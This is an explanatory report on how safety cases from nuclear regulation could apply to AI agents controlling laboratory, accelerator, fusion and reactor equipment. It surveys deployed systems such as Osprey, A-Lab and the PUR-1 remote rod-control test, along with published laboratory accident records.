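# Safety cases for AI agents that control laboratory and nuclear equipment

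## What is a safety case, and what must it show when an AI agent is at the controls?

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific place. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and aerospace have long relied on safety cases, and British law requires one for every licensed nuclear site. The organisation that operates the plant writes the case, runs the plant according to it and revises it as the plant changes.

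Researchers have since begun to adapt safety cases to artificial intelligence. The need is clearest when an AI agent controls physical equipment. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools or equipment, often with a language model deciding the steps. If the equipment is a furnace, a chemical reactor or a particle accelerator, a bad decision can burn, poison or irradiate the people nearby. Someone has to decide beforehand whether to let the agent control the equipment, and that person would read the safety case to make the decision.

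### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects a safety case to connect claims to evidence through arguments. *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, defines a claim as an assertion that can be verified, an argument as the reasoning that supports the claim, and evidence as the facts that support the argument, such as calculations, test results, operating records and data on human performance. The guide's sample claim is that nuclear fuel "maintains its integrity as a barrier to fission product release", meaning that the fuel keeps its radioactive contents in, both in normal operation and in the faults that engineers anticipate.

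A canteen's electric deep fryer can illustrate the parts of a safety case. The claim is that the oil will not catch fire, even if the fryer's thermostat fails. The argument is that the thermostat holds the oil near 180 °C, and if it sticks on, a separate cut-out with its own sensor switches off the power at 230 °C, well below the oil's ignition temperature. The evidence is the oil supplier's data sheet, a test in which an engineer disabled the thermostat and watched the cut-out work, and a log of monthly checks.

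Writing the case out also shows where it could fail. The fryer argument holds only while oil covers both sensors, and only for the oil and heating element it was written for. ONR therefore wants a safety case to state its scope, its assumptions and any limits on its validity, and to be open about weak points and uncertainty. The rules for daily use follow from the argument: the cook must fill the fryer to the line, use only the specified oil and test the cut-out every month. For an AI agent, the corresponding rules would set an operating envelope, the stated range of conditions and commands within which it may act.

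Whoever holds the legal duty remains responsible for the safety case. On a nuclear site, that is the licensee, the organisation with permission to run the facility. A licensee can buy analysis from contractors, but it must understand what it bought. In June 2026 the nuclear regulator, ONR, replaced two older guides with the current one. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR said it wanted cases to become working documents again, after years in which companies had produced them largely to satisfy the regulatory process.

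### Hazards and layers of protection

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* defines a hazard as anything with the potential to harm people. For equipment, it is useful to define a hazard more narrowly as a state that can lead to harm, such as fryer oil close to its ignition temperature. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity.

The thermostat is the fryer's control system, which keeps a process running as intended in normal operation. The cut-out is its protection system, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when something crosses a limit, whatever the control system is doing. A good protection system may go years without being triggered. An interlock blocks an action or forces a shutdown unless set conditions hold. For example, a switch stops a microwave oven from running with its door open.

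A demand is an occasion when the protection system has to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not. Suppose the thermostat sticks on once in ten years and the cut-out fails on one demand in a hundred. The oil then overheats unchecked 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. With a second cut-out of the same quality, the rate falls to 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in a hundred thousand years.

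That last multiplication is valid only if the two cut-outs fail independently. Burnt crumbs could coat both sensors at once. If that happens on one demand in a thousand, the pair fails at least that often, and the oil overheats once in ten thousand years at best, which is ten times as often as the multiplication gives. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards. They usually address it through diversity, which means using different designs for the same job. For example, a metal link that melts at a set temperature needs no electronic sensor, so a sensor fault doesn't affect it.

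Defence in depth applies the same idea to the whole installation, using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, divides these layers into five levels taken from international nuclear standards. ONR planned to publish the final text in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

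| Level | Aim in a nuclear facility | Counterpart on a deep fryer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation through sound design | A stable pan and a modest heating element |
| 2 | Detect abnormal operation and stop it from escalating | A temperature display and an alarm |
| 3 | Control foreseen faults before they become accidents | The separate cut-out |
| 4 | Control severe conditions that may exceed what the design allowed for | A lid and a fire blanket |
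| 5 | Limit the consequences of a radioactive release | Evacuation and the fire brigade |

The draft also ranks safeguards from most to least preferred. Removing the hazard altogether comes first, followed by passive measures, such as a fixed shield that needs no power or moving parts, then devices that act automatically, then devices that a person must switch on, and finally administrative measures, meaning procedures and instructions. A notice on the canteen wall that says "do not overheat the oil" is an administrative measure that may help, but nobody would base the safety case on it.

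### Goals in Britain, requirements in America

British law sets a safety goal and lets employers choose how to meet it. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer in Great Britain, whether it runs a university chemistry department or a power station, to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and regulators usually call this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

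The test comes from the 1949 court judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer may decline a further safety measure only when the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ONR summarises the test as two questions: what more could the organisation do, and why should it not do it? Whether the organisation can afford the measure is not part of the test.

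No statute defines how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk is low and around ten where it is higher. Suppose a laboratory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire each year and values the harm at £5 million. The expected loss is £5,000 a year, or £50,000 over ten years. At a factor of three, the laboratory could refuse a measure that removed the risk entirely only if the measure cost more than £150,000. The probabilities used in such calculations are often guesses, and ONR accepts the calculations only as a supplement to reasoned argument.

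In most cases nobody does this calculation, because ONR accepts "relevant good practice", the controls that have proved sufficient in similar circumstances, as a normal way to meet the duty. For novel equipment, such practice is only a starting point, and ONR expects a more detailed argument from first principles. ONR also uses numerical risk levels to decide where to direct its attention. For one person's annual risk of death from radiation accidents, the draft principles set an upper level of 1 in 10,000, above which ONR regards the risk as unacceptable, and a lower level of 1 in a million. A licensee that meets these levels must still make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

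In the United States, by contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets requirements, publishes guidance on how to meet them, and asks the applicant to show compliance. The final safety analysis report serves as the safety case. An application must contain this report under *Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report*, a section of the online federal code (eCFR). The report describes the facility, the basis of its design and the limits on its operation. NRC staff then judge the application against criteria in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2007). An applicant may depart from those criteria but must identify each difference. *Nuclear regulations in transition*, by Adelard, a British safety-case consultancy that has worked on research projects for the NRC, contrasts this "deterministic, compliance based approach" with the more probabilistic one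 used by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

Both approaches have drawbacks. UK Government's *Ways of Working* (2025) reports that British companies cannot tell when "enough evidence is enough", and some respond with needless caution and cost. American requirements are tied to the technology they were written for. The oldest reactor licensing rules, issued in 1956, assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions. The two countries' approaches have since moved closer together. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, an optional route that gives applicants more freedom to justify a design through risk analysis. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the commission proposed a wider overhaul, with more flexible, risk-informed rules for both existing and new plants.

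On British nuclear sites, Condition 23 of the standard site licence legally requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Other sites must also control risk, but the documents they need differ. Hospitals, factories and universities that work with radiation manage it mainly through risk assessments, and separate regulations on major chemical accidents require their own safety documents. A university chemistry laboratory that lets an AI agent control its equipment must assess the risk, and must record the significant findings if the university has five or more employees, but general law does not require it to produce a safety case.

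The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) acknowledged in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that existing engineering standards were not written with AI in mind. An American applicant therefore has few AI-specific criteria to comply with, and a British one has little established good practice to cite.

### What changes with an agent

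Flow chemistry replaces the flask with a long, narrow tube. Pumps push reagents dissolved in a flammable solvent through the tube, a heater raises the liquid above its normal boiling point, and a regulator at the outlet keeps the pressure high enough to stop it from boiling. An AI agent plans and runs the experiments. It sets the temperature, pressure, flow rates and mixture, reads the analysis of the output, and chooses the next run. A blockage can burst the tube, a leak can spray hot solvent that flashes into vapour and ignites, and a badly chosen mixture can release heat faster than the tube can shed it.

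An ordinary automated rig follows a script, so an engineer can check what would happen if each step went wrong before the rig starts. An AI agent chooses its steps as it works. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC make the same distinction between automation and autonomy. Automation follows rules fixed in advance, as a reactor protection system does when a reading passes a limit, while autonomy means responding to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated.

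A sequence of commands can be dangerous even when each command is harmless alone. Stopping the pumps and raising the heater's set point are each reasonable, but doing both heats reactive liquid that is sitting still in the tube. Since nobody can list the agent's sequences in advance, the safety case has to hold for any sequence the rig will accept. One way to achieve this is to restrict what the rig will accept. Instructing the agent never to exceed 150 °C is much weaker, because the safety case would still have to show that the agent obeys.

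An engineer cannot show that an AI agent is safe by reading its code. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical safety case as a chain of deduction. Designers build a system to a specification, analysts work out how each component can fail, and the claim about the whole rests on claims about the parts. A language model has no such specification. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text and find out afterwards what it can do, and its behaviour may shift with the wording of a request. The paper acknowledges that older safety cases already handled probabilities, human operators and gradual drift. But analysts cannot trace an agent's behaviour back to components, so evidence about the agent itself has to come largely from observing what it does. That evidence supports a weaker kind of conclusion than a proof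 or a circuit diagram.

The model may also change after the safety case is finished. Laboratories often depend on a language model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues point out that the company can update it without notice. In British nuclear practice, every modification goes through formal change control, and a full review of the safety case is expected at least every ten years. Change control depends on the owner knowing that something has changed, and a laboratory using a remotely hosted model may not know. The safety case would have to state how the laboratory keeps the model at the version it tested, or how it detects a new version and what it does then.

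An agent can also raise the risk without touching the protection system, by making it needed more often. If the fryer's thermostat stuck once a year instead of once every ten years, the oil would overheat unchecked ten times as often, even though the cut-out was as reliable as before. In a nuclear example from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, an AI system that only analyses maintenance data recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often, and each shutdown is a demand on the reactor's safety systems. On the flow-chemistry rig, an agent seeking a better yield may keep the temperature just below the limit, where every small overshoot is a demand. A safety case therefore needs a bound on how often the agent will place a demand on the cut-out, as well as a figure for the cut-out's reliability.

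ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) suggests that when the risks of a new AI system are unclear, licensees may need extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until they understand the system better. Both applications that ONR examined in that project used machine learning to interpret and sort images, a much more limited task than setting the temperature and pressure of a tube of solvent.

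## What do AI agents already control in laboratories and nuclear facilities?

AI systems already work in facilities with serious hazards, but what they can control varies greatly. At power stations they mostly search documents. At some particle accelerators a language model can change machine settings once an operator approves its plan. In self-driving laboratories, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. AI control of fission reactors has been much more limited. In July 2026 researchers in Idaho remotely adjusted the power of a small university reactor in Indiana and described the result as autonomous control. An ordinary control loop did at least part of that work, and may have done all of it on the real reactor.

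### Advice at power stations

Most AI at nuclear power stations helps staff search procedures, drawings and maintenance records, which can run to millions of pages at a single plant. NIVA, an AI assistant for the nuclear industry, searches documents and supports staff. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in 2024 that it would install a similar search tool, Neutron, at Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear power station. A wrong answer from such a tool can do harm, but only if a person acts on it, for instance if an engineer relies on it to schedule maintenance less often.

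Purdue University's research reactor, PUR-1, has an assistant of the same type. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model interface that searches operators' logs, procedures and technical specifications together with live data. The screen shows the answer, the passages behind it and a trace of the steps that led to it, so an operator can check them. The paper's example is a question about the reactor's interlocks. Separate software, not the language model, controls anything that moves.

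The industry is wary of going further. *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Agarwal, 2025) presented preliminary survey results from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government centre for nuclear research. In the survey, 64% of respondents said they were not comfortable with AI as part of a nuclear plant's autonomous control system, and 13% said they were. Only 34% thought autonomous control needed AI. Respondents ranked the regulatory path as the biggest obstacle, ahead of cybersecurity and cost.

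### Agents at X-ray and accelerator facilities

The Advanced Photon Source, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, sends electrons around a ring at nearly the speed of light to produce intense X-rays. Visiting scientists use the X-rays at dozens of stations called beamlines, each with its own motors, optics and detectors. Many visitors don't have time to learn to run a beamline.

In *Opportunities for retrieval and tool augmented large language models in scientific facilities*, Prince, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave a language model access to facility documents and instrument software. A scientist could ask it how to do something or tell it in ordinary language to operate the instrument. In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025) tested agents on an X-ray nanoprobe, which examines very small regions of a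 sample, and on a robotic station that makes and measures materials. They describe a pipeline that lets a person correct the agents, which can reuse the corrections in later tasks.

These agents move physical equipment, so a bad command could drive a sample into a detector and wreck an expensive instrument. Exposing a person to the X-ray beam is much harder, because shielded rooms and interlocks protect people whether a human or an agent is giving the commands.

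At the Advanced Light Source, a similar machine in Berkeley, California, the agent works on the accelerator itself. Its software framework, Osprey, turns an operator's request into a written plan, finds the relevant control channels among the hundreds of thousands on the machine, and writes a program to carry out the plan. *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility Particle Accelerator* (Hellert et al., 2025) describes a trial in which a user asked how the size of the electron beam changes as certain magnet arrays open and close. The system looked up the arrays' recent range of movement, wrote a script to step them through it, measured the beam at each step and plotted the results. Preparation took about a hundredth of the time an expert would have needed to write the script by hand.

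An operator can read Osprey's plan before any equipment moves. This check depends on how carefully the operator reads the plan, and a plan that Osprey generates in a minute may contain many steps.

### Robots and furnaces

Chemistry laboratories have given AI agents more control over the choice of experiment. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4, now a very old model, to web search, a programming tool and a robot that dispenses liquids. They asked the system, Coscientist, to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. It looked up conditions, chose reagents and wrote the robot's instructions. When its script used a wrong command for the heating and shaking module, it consulted the manual and corrected the script. People carried plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

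The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses more dangerous equipment. Its robots mix powders, load them into furnaces and analyse the products with X-rays. Software proposes a recipe and tries another if less than half of the product is the intended material. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported 17 days of continuous operation. Chemists later disputed how many of the products were new. The software chose what went into a hot furnace, and at what temperature, with nobody approving each run, which matters more for a safety case than the chemistry does.

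### The PUR-1 experiment

The PUR-1 reactor sits in a pool of water under the Purdue campus. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewed Facility Operating License* limits it to 12 kilowatts of heat, with normal operation at 10 kilowatts or less. Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares the output to about ten microwave ovens. A large power reactor produces around 3 million kilowatts of heat, or 250,000 times PUR-1's limit. PUR-1's instrumentation and control have been fully digital since 2019, so computers handle the sensors, logic and actuators that run and protect it.

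Three control rods regulate the reactor. The July test used a separate auxiliary rod, which Purdue had installed in the pool for experiments. It consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container, on an aluminium arm that a small actuator moves. The rod displaces water as it moves. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily, so the rod's position slightly changes the reactor's power.

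Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a system that linked supercomputers in Idaho, Purdue's PUR-1 reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The system also connected the supercomputers to the reactor's digital twin, a computer model that tracks the real reactor as it runs. Software calculated how the auxiliary rod should move, and DeepLynx, the laboratory's data platform, delivered the instruction. The rod then moved, changing the reactor's power. The team used the system to hold the power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations, without anyone at Purdue moving a control rod by hand.

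The researchers began with a conventional digital control loop, which makes such corrections by a fixed rule. They then made the loop more autonomous by adding a reinforcement-learning model, software that learns by trial and error which actions score best. INL called the demonstration a first, but *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) limits that claim to the United States.

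#### What the remote software could reach

Theos and colleagues explain how Purdue isolates the digital twin from the reactor's own controls. Reactor data leave through a data diode, a device that lets information out and nothing back in. The twin can send commands only to the auxiliary rod's separate controller. Neither a software error in Idaho nor an intruder in the cloud service could withdraw the main control rods or disable the safety system through that route.

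The diode separates the computers, but the auxiliary rod still acts on the same chain reaction as the control rods. The harm it could do depends on how much it can change the reactivity, which measures how far a chain reaction is from exactly sustaining itself. Power is steady when reactivity is zero and rises when it is positive. About 0.75% of the neutrons in PUR-1 emerge late, with delays from a fraction of a second to more than a minute. As long as the reactivity stays well below that share, these neutrons keep the rise in power slow.

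Based on the equation and neutron data that Theos and colleagues use, a reactivity of 0.00064 would double the reactor's power about every 70 seconds once the rise had settled. That leaves ample time for an automatic shutdown. Above about 0.0075, the chain reaction can sustain itself without delayed neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. A safety case for the auxiliary rod would therefore need to include the rod's total reactivity and top speed, whichever controller is attached.

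Purdue measured the rod's effect by moving it in small steps while an operator offset each change. Theos and colleagues call the reactivity changes small. Past 30 centimetres of travel, each step changed the neutron count so little that detector error made up much of the reading. INL's announcement does not include the reactivity that the rod added in July or the reactor's power at the time. The licence limits the power to 12 kilowatts.

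#### Did the learned model move the real rod?

In its announcement, INL describes the learned model as running inside software that simulates the reactor's physics. It's unclear whether the model acted only on a simulated reactor or sent commands from that software to the real rod. INL also describes live autonomous adjustments, but doesn't specify which controller made them.

Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives the same account but describes the learned model as the simulator, which adds to the confusion. Theos and colleagues, writing a month after the announcement, list reinforcement learning among the methods for controlling the auxiliary rod. But their controller results come from the standard industrial rule for correcting an error and from model predictive control, which forecasts the reactor's response and picks the best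 movement within limits on power, reactivity and rate of change.

In the July test, an automatic loop running in another state moved a rod in a real reactor. The public documents do not show that a learned model has ever done this, and an applicant should not cite the test as evidence that one can do it safely.

#### Under what authority?

INL's announcement doesn't mention a specific approval for the test. It says the approach aligns with NRC requirements because the new system works alongside the reactor's safety controls and does not replace them. The probable route is approval as a movable experiment, which the licence defines as one that may move in or near the core while the reactor is operating. The auxiliary rod fits that description. The licence's technical specifications limit the reactivity of experiments and set out how Purdue must review and approve them. Purdue University's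 *Requested Additional Information in Response to RAIs* (2012) records that the NRC pressed Purdue on that process during the licence renewal.

On this reading, Purdue treated the test as one more reactor experiment under its existing licence, with no separate permission for AI. Federal rules for reactor licences also require a licensed operator, present at the controls, to know about and consent to the use of any other equipment that could affect the reactor's power. Purdue, in Indiana, remained responsible even though the supercomputers were in Idaho.

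The technical specifications in PUR-1's licence already allowed automatic power control. They let a servo-controller (a device that adjusts position automatically) move the regulating rod, a weak control rod that holds the power steady. The distance, the cloud connection and the attempt to add a learned model were new in July.

#### How far the digital twin can be trusted

Theos and colleagues compared the twin's power predictions with measurements as operators twice took the reactor from zero to 10% power, then up to 65% and back to zero. The predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2% on average. That is accurate enough to help an operator anticipate changes in power but poorly suited to enforcing a limit, since PUR-1's cap is only 20% above its normal maximum.

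The auxiliary rod's position was also hard to measure because its ultrasonic sensor picked up reflections from nearby objects and sometimes gave wildly wrong values. The researchers moved the sensor and averaged its readings. Timing was another constraint, since the twin has one second to complete each cycle and encrypted transmission took about 390 milliseconds in separate tests.

These errors matter for a second Purdue scheme, which checks an action before carrying it out. In slides on the project, Chatzidakis (2026), PUR-1's associate director, describes software that identifies what the reactor is doing, applies fixed rules to narrow the possible actions, and forecasts the result of each one. A scoring system then picks the best and rules out any action that would break a safety constraint. Because this last check relies on forecasts, a wrong forecast can let a dangerous action through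 or block a safe one, so the scheme still needs a protection system that responds to the reactor's measured state.

### Learned controllers in fusion machines

Learned controllers have gone further in fusion research. Fusion machines use magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. The plasma can become unstable within a few thousandths of a second. A control failure can damage the machine but cannot set off a runaway chain reaction, so the risk is easier to accept than in a fission reactor.

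*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a learned controller built into the control system of DIII-D, a large fusion machine in San Diego. Normally, software calculates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements 4,000 times a second, and conventional controllers then adjust 18 magnet coils. The learned controller skips the shape calculation and sends commands to the devices that set the coils' voltage. Operators can run a conventional control loop alongside it at 20,000 cycles a second to hold the plasma's vertical position.

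*AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that Princeton researchers have built a more general framework, PACMAN, and tried it in five experiments on a working fusion system. People set the goals and the software makes the split-second decisions. Nobody could approve each action at that speed, so a safety case could not rely on human approval to catch a bad one.

### Plans and simulations

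Other reactor projects are at an earlier stage. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) tests a reactor-control model only in simulators. INL and Purdue are developing ACORN, a controller that predicts a reactor's behaviour and plans ahead. Unlike the auxiliary-rod system, ACORN is meant to be tested with PUR-1's own digital control system. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) lists AI prediction that runs faster than real time among the controller's main features.

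In September 2025 ACORN was still running on a mathematical model of PUR-1, and Agarwal's results from that stage show why controllers are tested in simulation first. When the controllers acted once per second, a conventional controller tracked the target power more closely than either version of ACORN, one of which used a neural network. When the interval rose to five seconds, the neural-network version's error grew more than 3,000-fold, from about 0.0006 to 2.09. At ten seconds it fell back to about 0.001. Agarwal's slides don't explain the jump, which could come from a fault in the controller, the test or the table. An applicant would have to find the cause before connecting the controller to a reactor.

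China's accelerator-driven advanced nuclear energy system (ADANES) is a plan for a complete energy system and provides no record of an AI agent in operation. In an accelerator-driven system, a particle accelerator supplies neutrons to a reactor that cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, so switching off the beam stops the reaction. Chinese researchers have built and run a prototype accelerator in Lanzhou. In 2021, construction began on a larger research facility in Huizhou, meant to connect an accelerator to a small reactor.

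### Placing the systems on a scale

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261, 2023) offers a notional scale of autonomy for commercial nuclear activities. Level 0 means no AI. At level 1, AI gives insight that does not affect plant safety or control. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets each one and carries it out. At level 3, AI decides and acts under human supervision, and at level 4, it does so without supervision.

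The NRC has not classified the systems below. The placements apply its definitions, including to laboratories for which it did not write them.

| System | What the software can move | Who decides | NRC level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIVA, Neutron and PUR-1's document assistant | Nothing | Staff | 1 |
| PUR-1 digital twin, advising operators | Nothing until an operator acts | Operator | 2 |
| Agents at the Advanced Photon Source | Beamline instruments and a robotic station | Agent, with human correction | Between 2 and 3 |
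| Osprey at the Advanced Light Source | Accelerator settings | Agent proposes, operator approves | Between 2 and 3 |
| Coscientist | Liquid-handling robot and heater | Agent | 3 |
| A-Lab | Robots and furnaces | Software | 3 |
| PUR-1 conventional loop | Auxiliary rod | Fixed rule | 0 |
| PUR-1 learned model | Auxiliary rod or a simulation of it | Learned model | 3 if it moved the real rod |
| DIII-D learned controller and PACMAN | Fusion machine controls, including magnet coils at DIII-D | Learned model, within human goals | 3 |
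| ADANES | Nothing yet | Not applicable | None |

Osprey does not fit the scale well. At level 2 a person carries out the recommendation, and at level 3 the machine makes the decision. With Osprey, a person approves a whole plan and the machine then carries out every step.

The scale also leaves out how much physical harm the equipment could do. Coscientist, which heats small amounts of liquid, and a controller for a fusion machine are both at level 3. The PUR-1 loop is at level 0 because its rule is fixed, but it moved a rod in a working reactor. An assessor would need to know both the level and how much energy, radiation or toxic material the equipment could release if every command were wrong.

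## What has gone wrong in automated laboratories, and how do AI agents fail there?

Published accounts of accidents in self-driving laboratories mostly describe small events, such as broken glass, spilled samples and robot arms hitting instruments. None of the accounts below attributes an accident to an AI agent. That is weak evidence that agents are safe, because few laboratories publish their accidents. Researchers have learned more about how agents might fail by planting faults in laboratory software and testing language models on laboratory problems.

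### Accidents and near misses

The most detailed account comes from the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. A robot arm there carries vials to a machine that weighs out powder behind a glass door. The experiment script has to open the door before the arm moves in. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) report in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* that programmers have forgotten to include that command, and the door has broken as a result. One researcher at the lab also described driving the arm into nearby equipment. In both cases the machine followed a person's mistaken instructions. AI played no part, and Wattoo and colleagues report no injuries.

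Devices in the lab have some built-in limits, such as the hotplate's maximum temperature setting. But a robot arm's built-in software may stop it from hitting the floor and still let it hit another arm, because the software covers only one device.

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix powders and load furnaces, a fault during the night stops the run. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, lists a jammed rack, a spilled sample and a starting material running out as examples. The robots can't always recover by themselves, so the system alerts a graduate student, who logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem. Halting is a reasonable response to these ordinary machinery and supply faults. It would be a weaker response to an overheating reactor, because stopping the robots doesn't cool the reactor.

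A halt also depends on the system detecting the fault. *PREVENT* (2025) reports that the laser and force sensors on mobile robots in chemistry laboratories do not detect small hazards on the floor, such as a vial, a contaminated glove or a spill. A robot may also fail to detect that it has dropped a vial. *LabRobFail* (2026) sorts robot failures in chemistry laboratories into 11 types, including omitted steps, reversed steps and objects slipping from the gripper. The Hein Lab's broken door resulted from an omitted step.

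Laboratories can lose safeguards without having an accident. At the Berlinguette Lab, also at the University of British Columbia, staff told Wattoo and colleagues that they had stopped using safety sensors, which could malfunction or raise frequent false alarms. A safety case that relied on those sensors would have been wrong once staff stopped using them.

### Why the record is thin

Self-driving laboratories have no general duty to report small accidents and no shared register for them. Laws that do count laboratory accidents may count only those that injure someone. South Korea's laboratory safety law requires an injury that needs more than three days of treatment, so a broken glass door alone would not count. *Analysis of accidents in chemistry/chemical engineering laboratories in Korea* (Kim, Jo and Roh) used that standard and counted 1,380 accidents in the country's chemical laboratories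 from 2015 to 2021.

Some institutions publish their own incident reports. The University of Texas has posted reports on incidents including a column explosion in 2021 and a refrigerator fire in 2012, but anyone who wanted a national picture would have to search one university at a time. Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer* concludes that even for ordinary academic laboratories, the data are too poor to understand the hazards fully. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* calls on researchers to publish the error rate of each step, how their systems failed and whether they recovered. Until they do, a paper that mentions no accidents is little evidence that none happened. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat any robot capability that a paper does not report as unrecorded rather than absent, a rule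 that also suits accidents.

Near misses are even harder to count. *Cases of near misses in chemical laboratories of universities and their countermeasures* (Akitsu and Nakane, 2024) defines them as unexpected and dangerous or problematic situations in daily work, and lists carelessness and ignorance among the causes. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* describes a university explosion that followed clear warnings. The day before, static sparks had jumped several times in ungrounded metal equipment, once with an audible crack inside a pressure vessel. Nobody investigated the cause or told the rest of the university. People nearby noticed the sparks, but a laboratory running overnight without staff would have needed a sensor to detect them.

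#### What ordinary accident figures can tell

Accident figures are easy to misuse. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI models on laboratory safety, cites American figures for accidental chemical releases between April 2020 and July 2024: 57 deaths, 227 serious injuries and 197 cases of substantial property damage. Those figures are not specific to laboratories. The Korean count is, but calculating a rate would also require the number of laboratories and the hours that people worked in them.

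An assessor can still use ordinary accidents to list hazards and estimate the worst outcome, because a flammable solvent burns the same way whether a student or an agent heats it. Past accidents are a less reliable guide to frequency, because automation makes some accidents more likely and others less likely. Automation also means that fewer people stand near the equipment. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* notes that these laboratories typically handle small amounts of reagent, which limits the size of most chemical accidents, but not of a biological release, since organisms multiply. But lithium batteries in mobile robots could make a fire worse, according to *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a camera system that watches for such dangers.

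Running equipment around the clock can leave no time for maintenance. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 216 Fire in processing plant laboratory* describes an ordinary laboratory where staff used a fume cupboard so continuously that they could not carry out scheduled maintenance on its lining. The fire-resistant coating wore away, the panel behind it caught fire, and the fire destroyed the laboratory, though nobody was hurt. A self-driving laboratory that schedules experiments into every free hour could wear out its equipment in the same way.

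Accidents so far may also have been small because these laboratories have done only modest work. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) warns of accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures as the laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry.

### How an agent can create a hazard

A laboratory computer usually checks that a command refers to an existing device, has its number in the right format and is spelled correctly, but a command that passes these checks can still be unsafe. On the flow-chemistry rig, for example, stopping the pumps and turning up the heater are both valid commands, but the combination is dangerous. *Safe-SDL* (2026) uses the term "syntax-to-safety gap" for the difference between an AI system's ability to write commands that a machine will accept and the physical safety of carrying them out, and proposes to close the gap with safeguards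 outside the AI model.

Some of the best evidence on these failures comes from mistakes that people introduced on purpose. Wattoo and colleagues built RABIT, a program that checks each command against a set of rules before it reaches the equipment. To test it, they asked a collaborator to act as a naive programmer and put mistakes into working experiment scripts. They ran the scripts on a low-cost copy of the laboratory, with small robot arms and cardboard instruments. A person chose these mistakes, but an agent writing scripts could make the same ones.

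#### A plausible but dangerous protocol

Language models can write a procedure that reads well but relies on a false claim. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* warns that they make up reactions and produce false safety instructions, and that their knowledge goes out of date as chemists discover new hazards.

Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o, now a very old model, which pair of chemicals is more toxic together than their separate effects would suggest. GPT-4o chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride, reasoning that both damage the liver, but the effects of that pair only add up. The right answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents. An agent working from GPT-4o's answer might plan to use ethanol to rinse a vessel that had held chlorinated solvent, without extra ventilation.

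#### A wrong number, unit or reagent

The Hein Lab's script rejects any request to dispense more than 10 milligrams of powder at a time. This check would catch a thousandfold error, such as an agent writing 5 grams instead of 5 milligrams, but it would not catch a request for 5 milligrams of the wrong powder.

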